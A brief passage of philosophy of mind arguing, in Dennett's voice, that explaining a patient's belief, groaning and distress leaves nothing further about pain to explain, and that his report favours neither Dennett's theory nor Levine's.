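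Dennett would answer that once we have explained the patient's belief, his groaning, his loss of sleep and his wish for the pain to stop, there is nothing left to explain. The patient's report is no more evidence for this theory of pain than for Levine's view, because both imply that he would say his tooth hurts.
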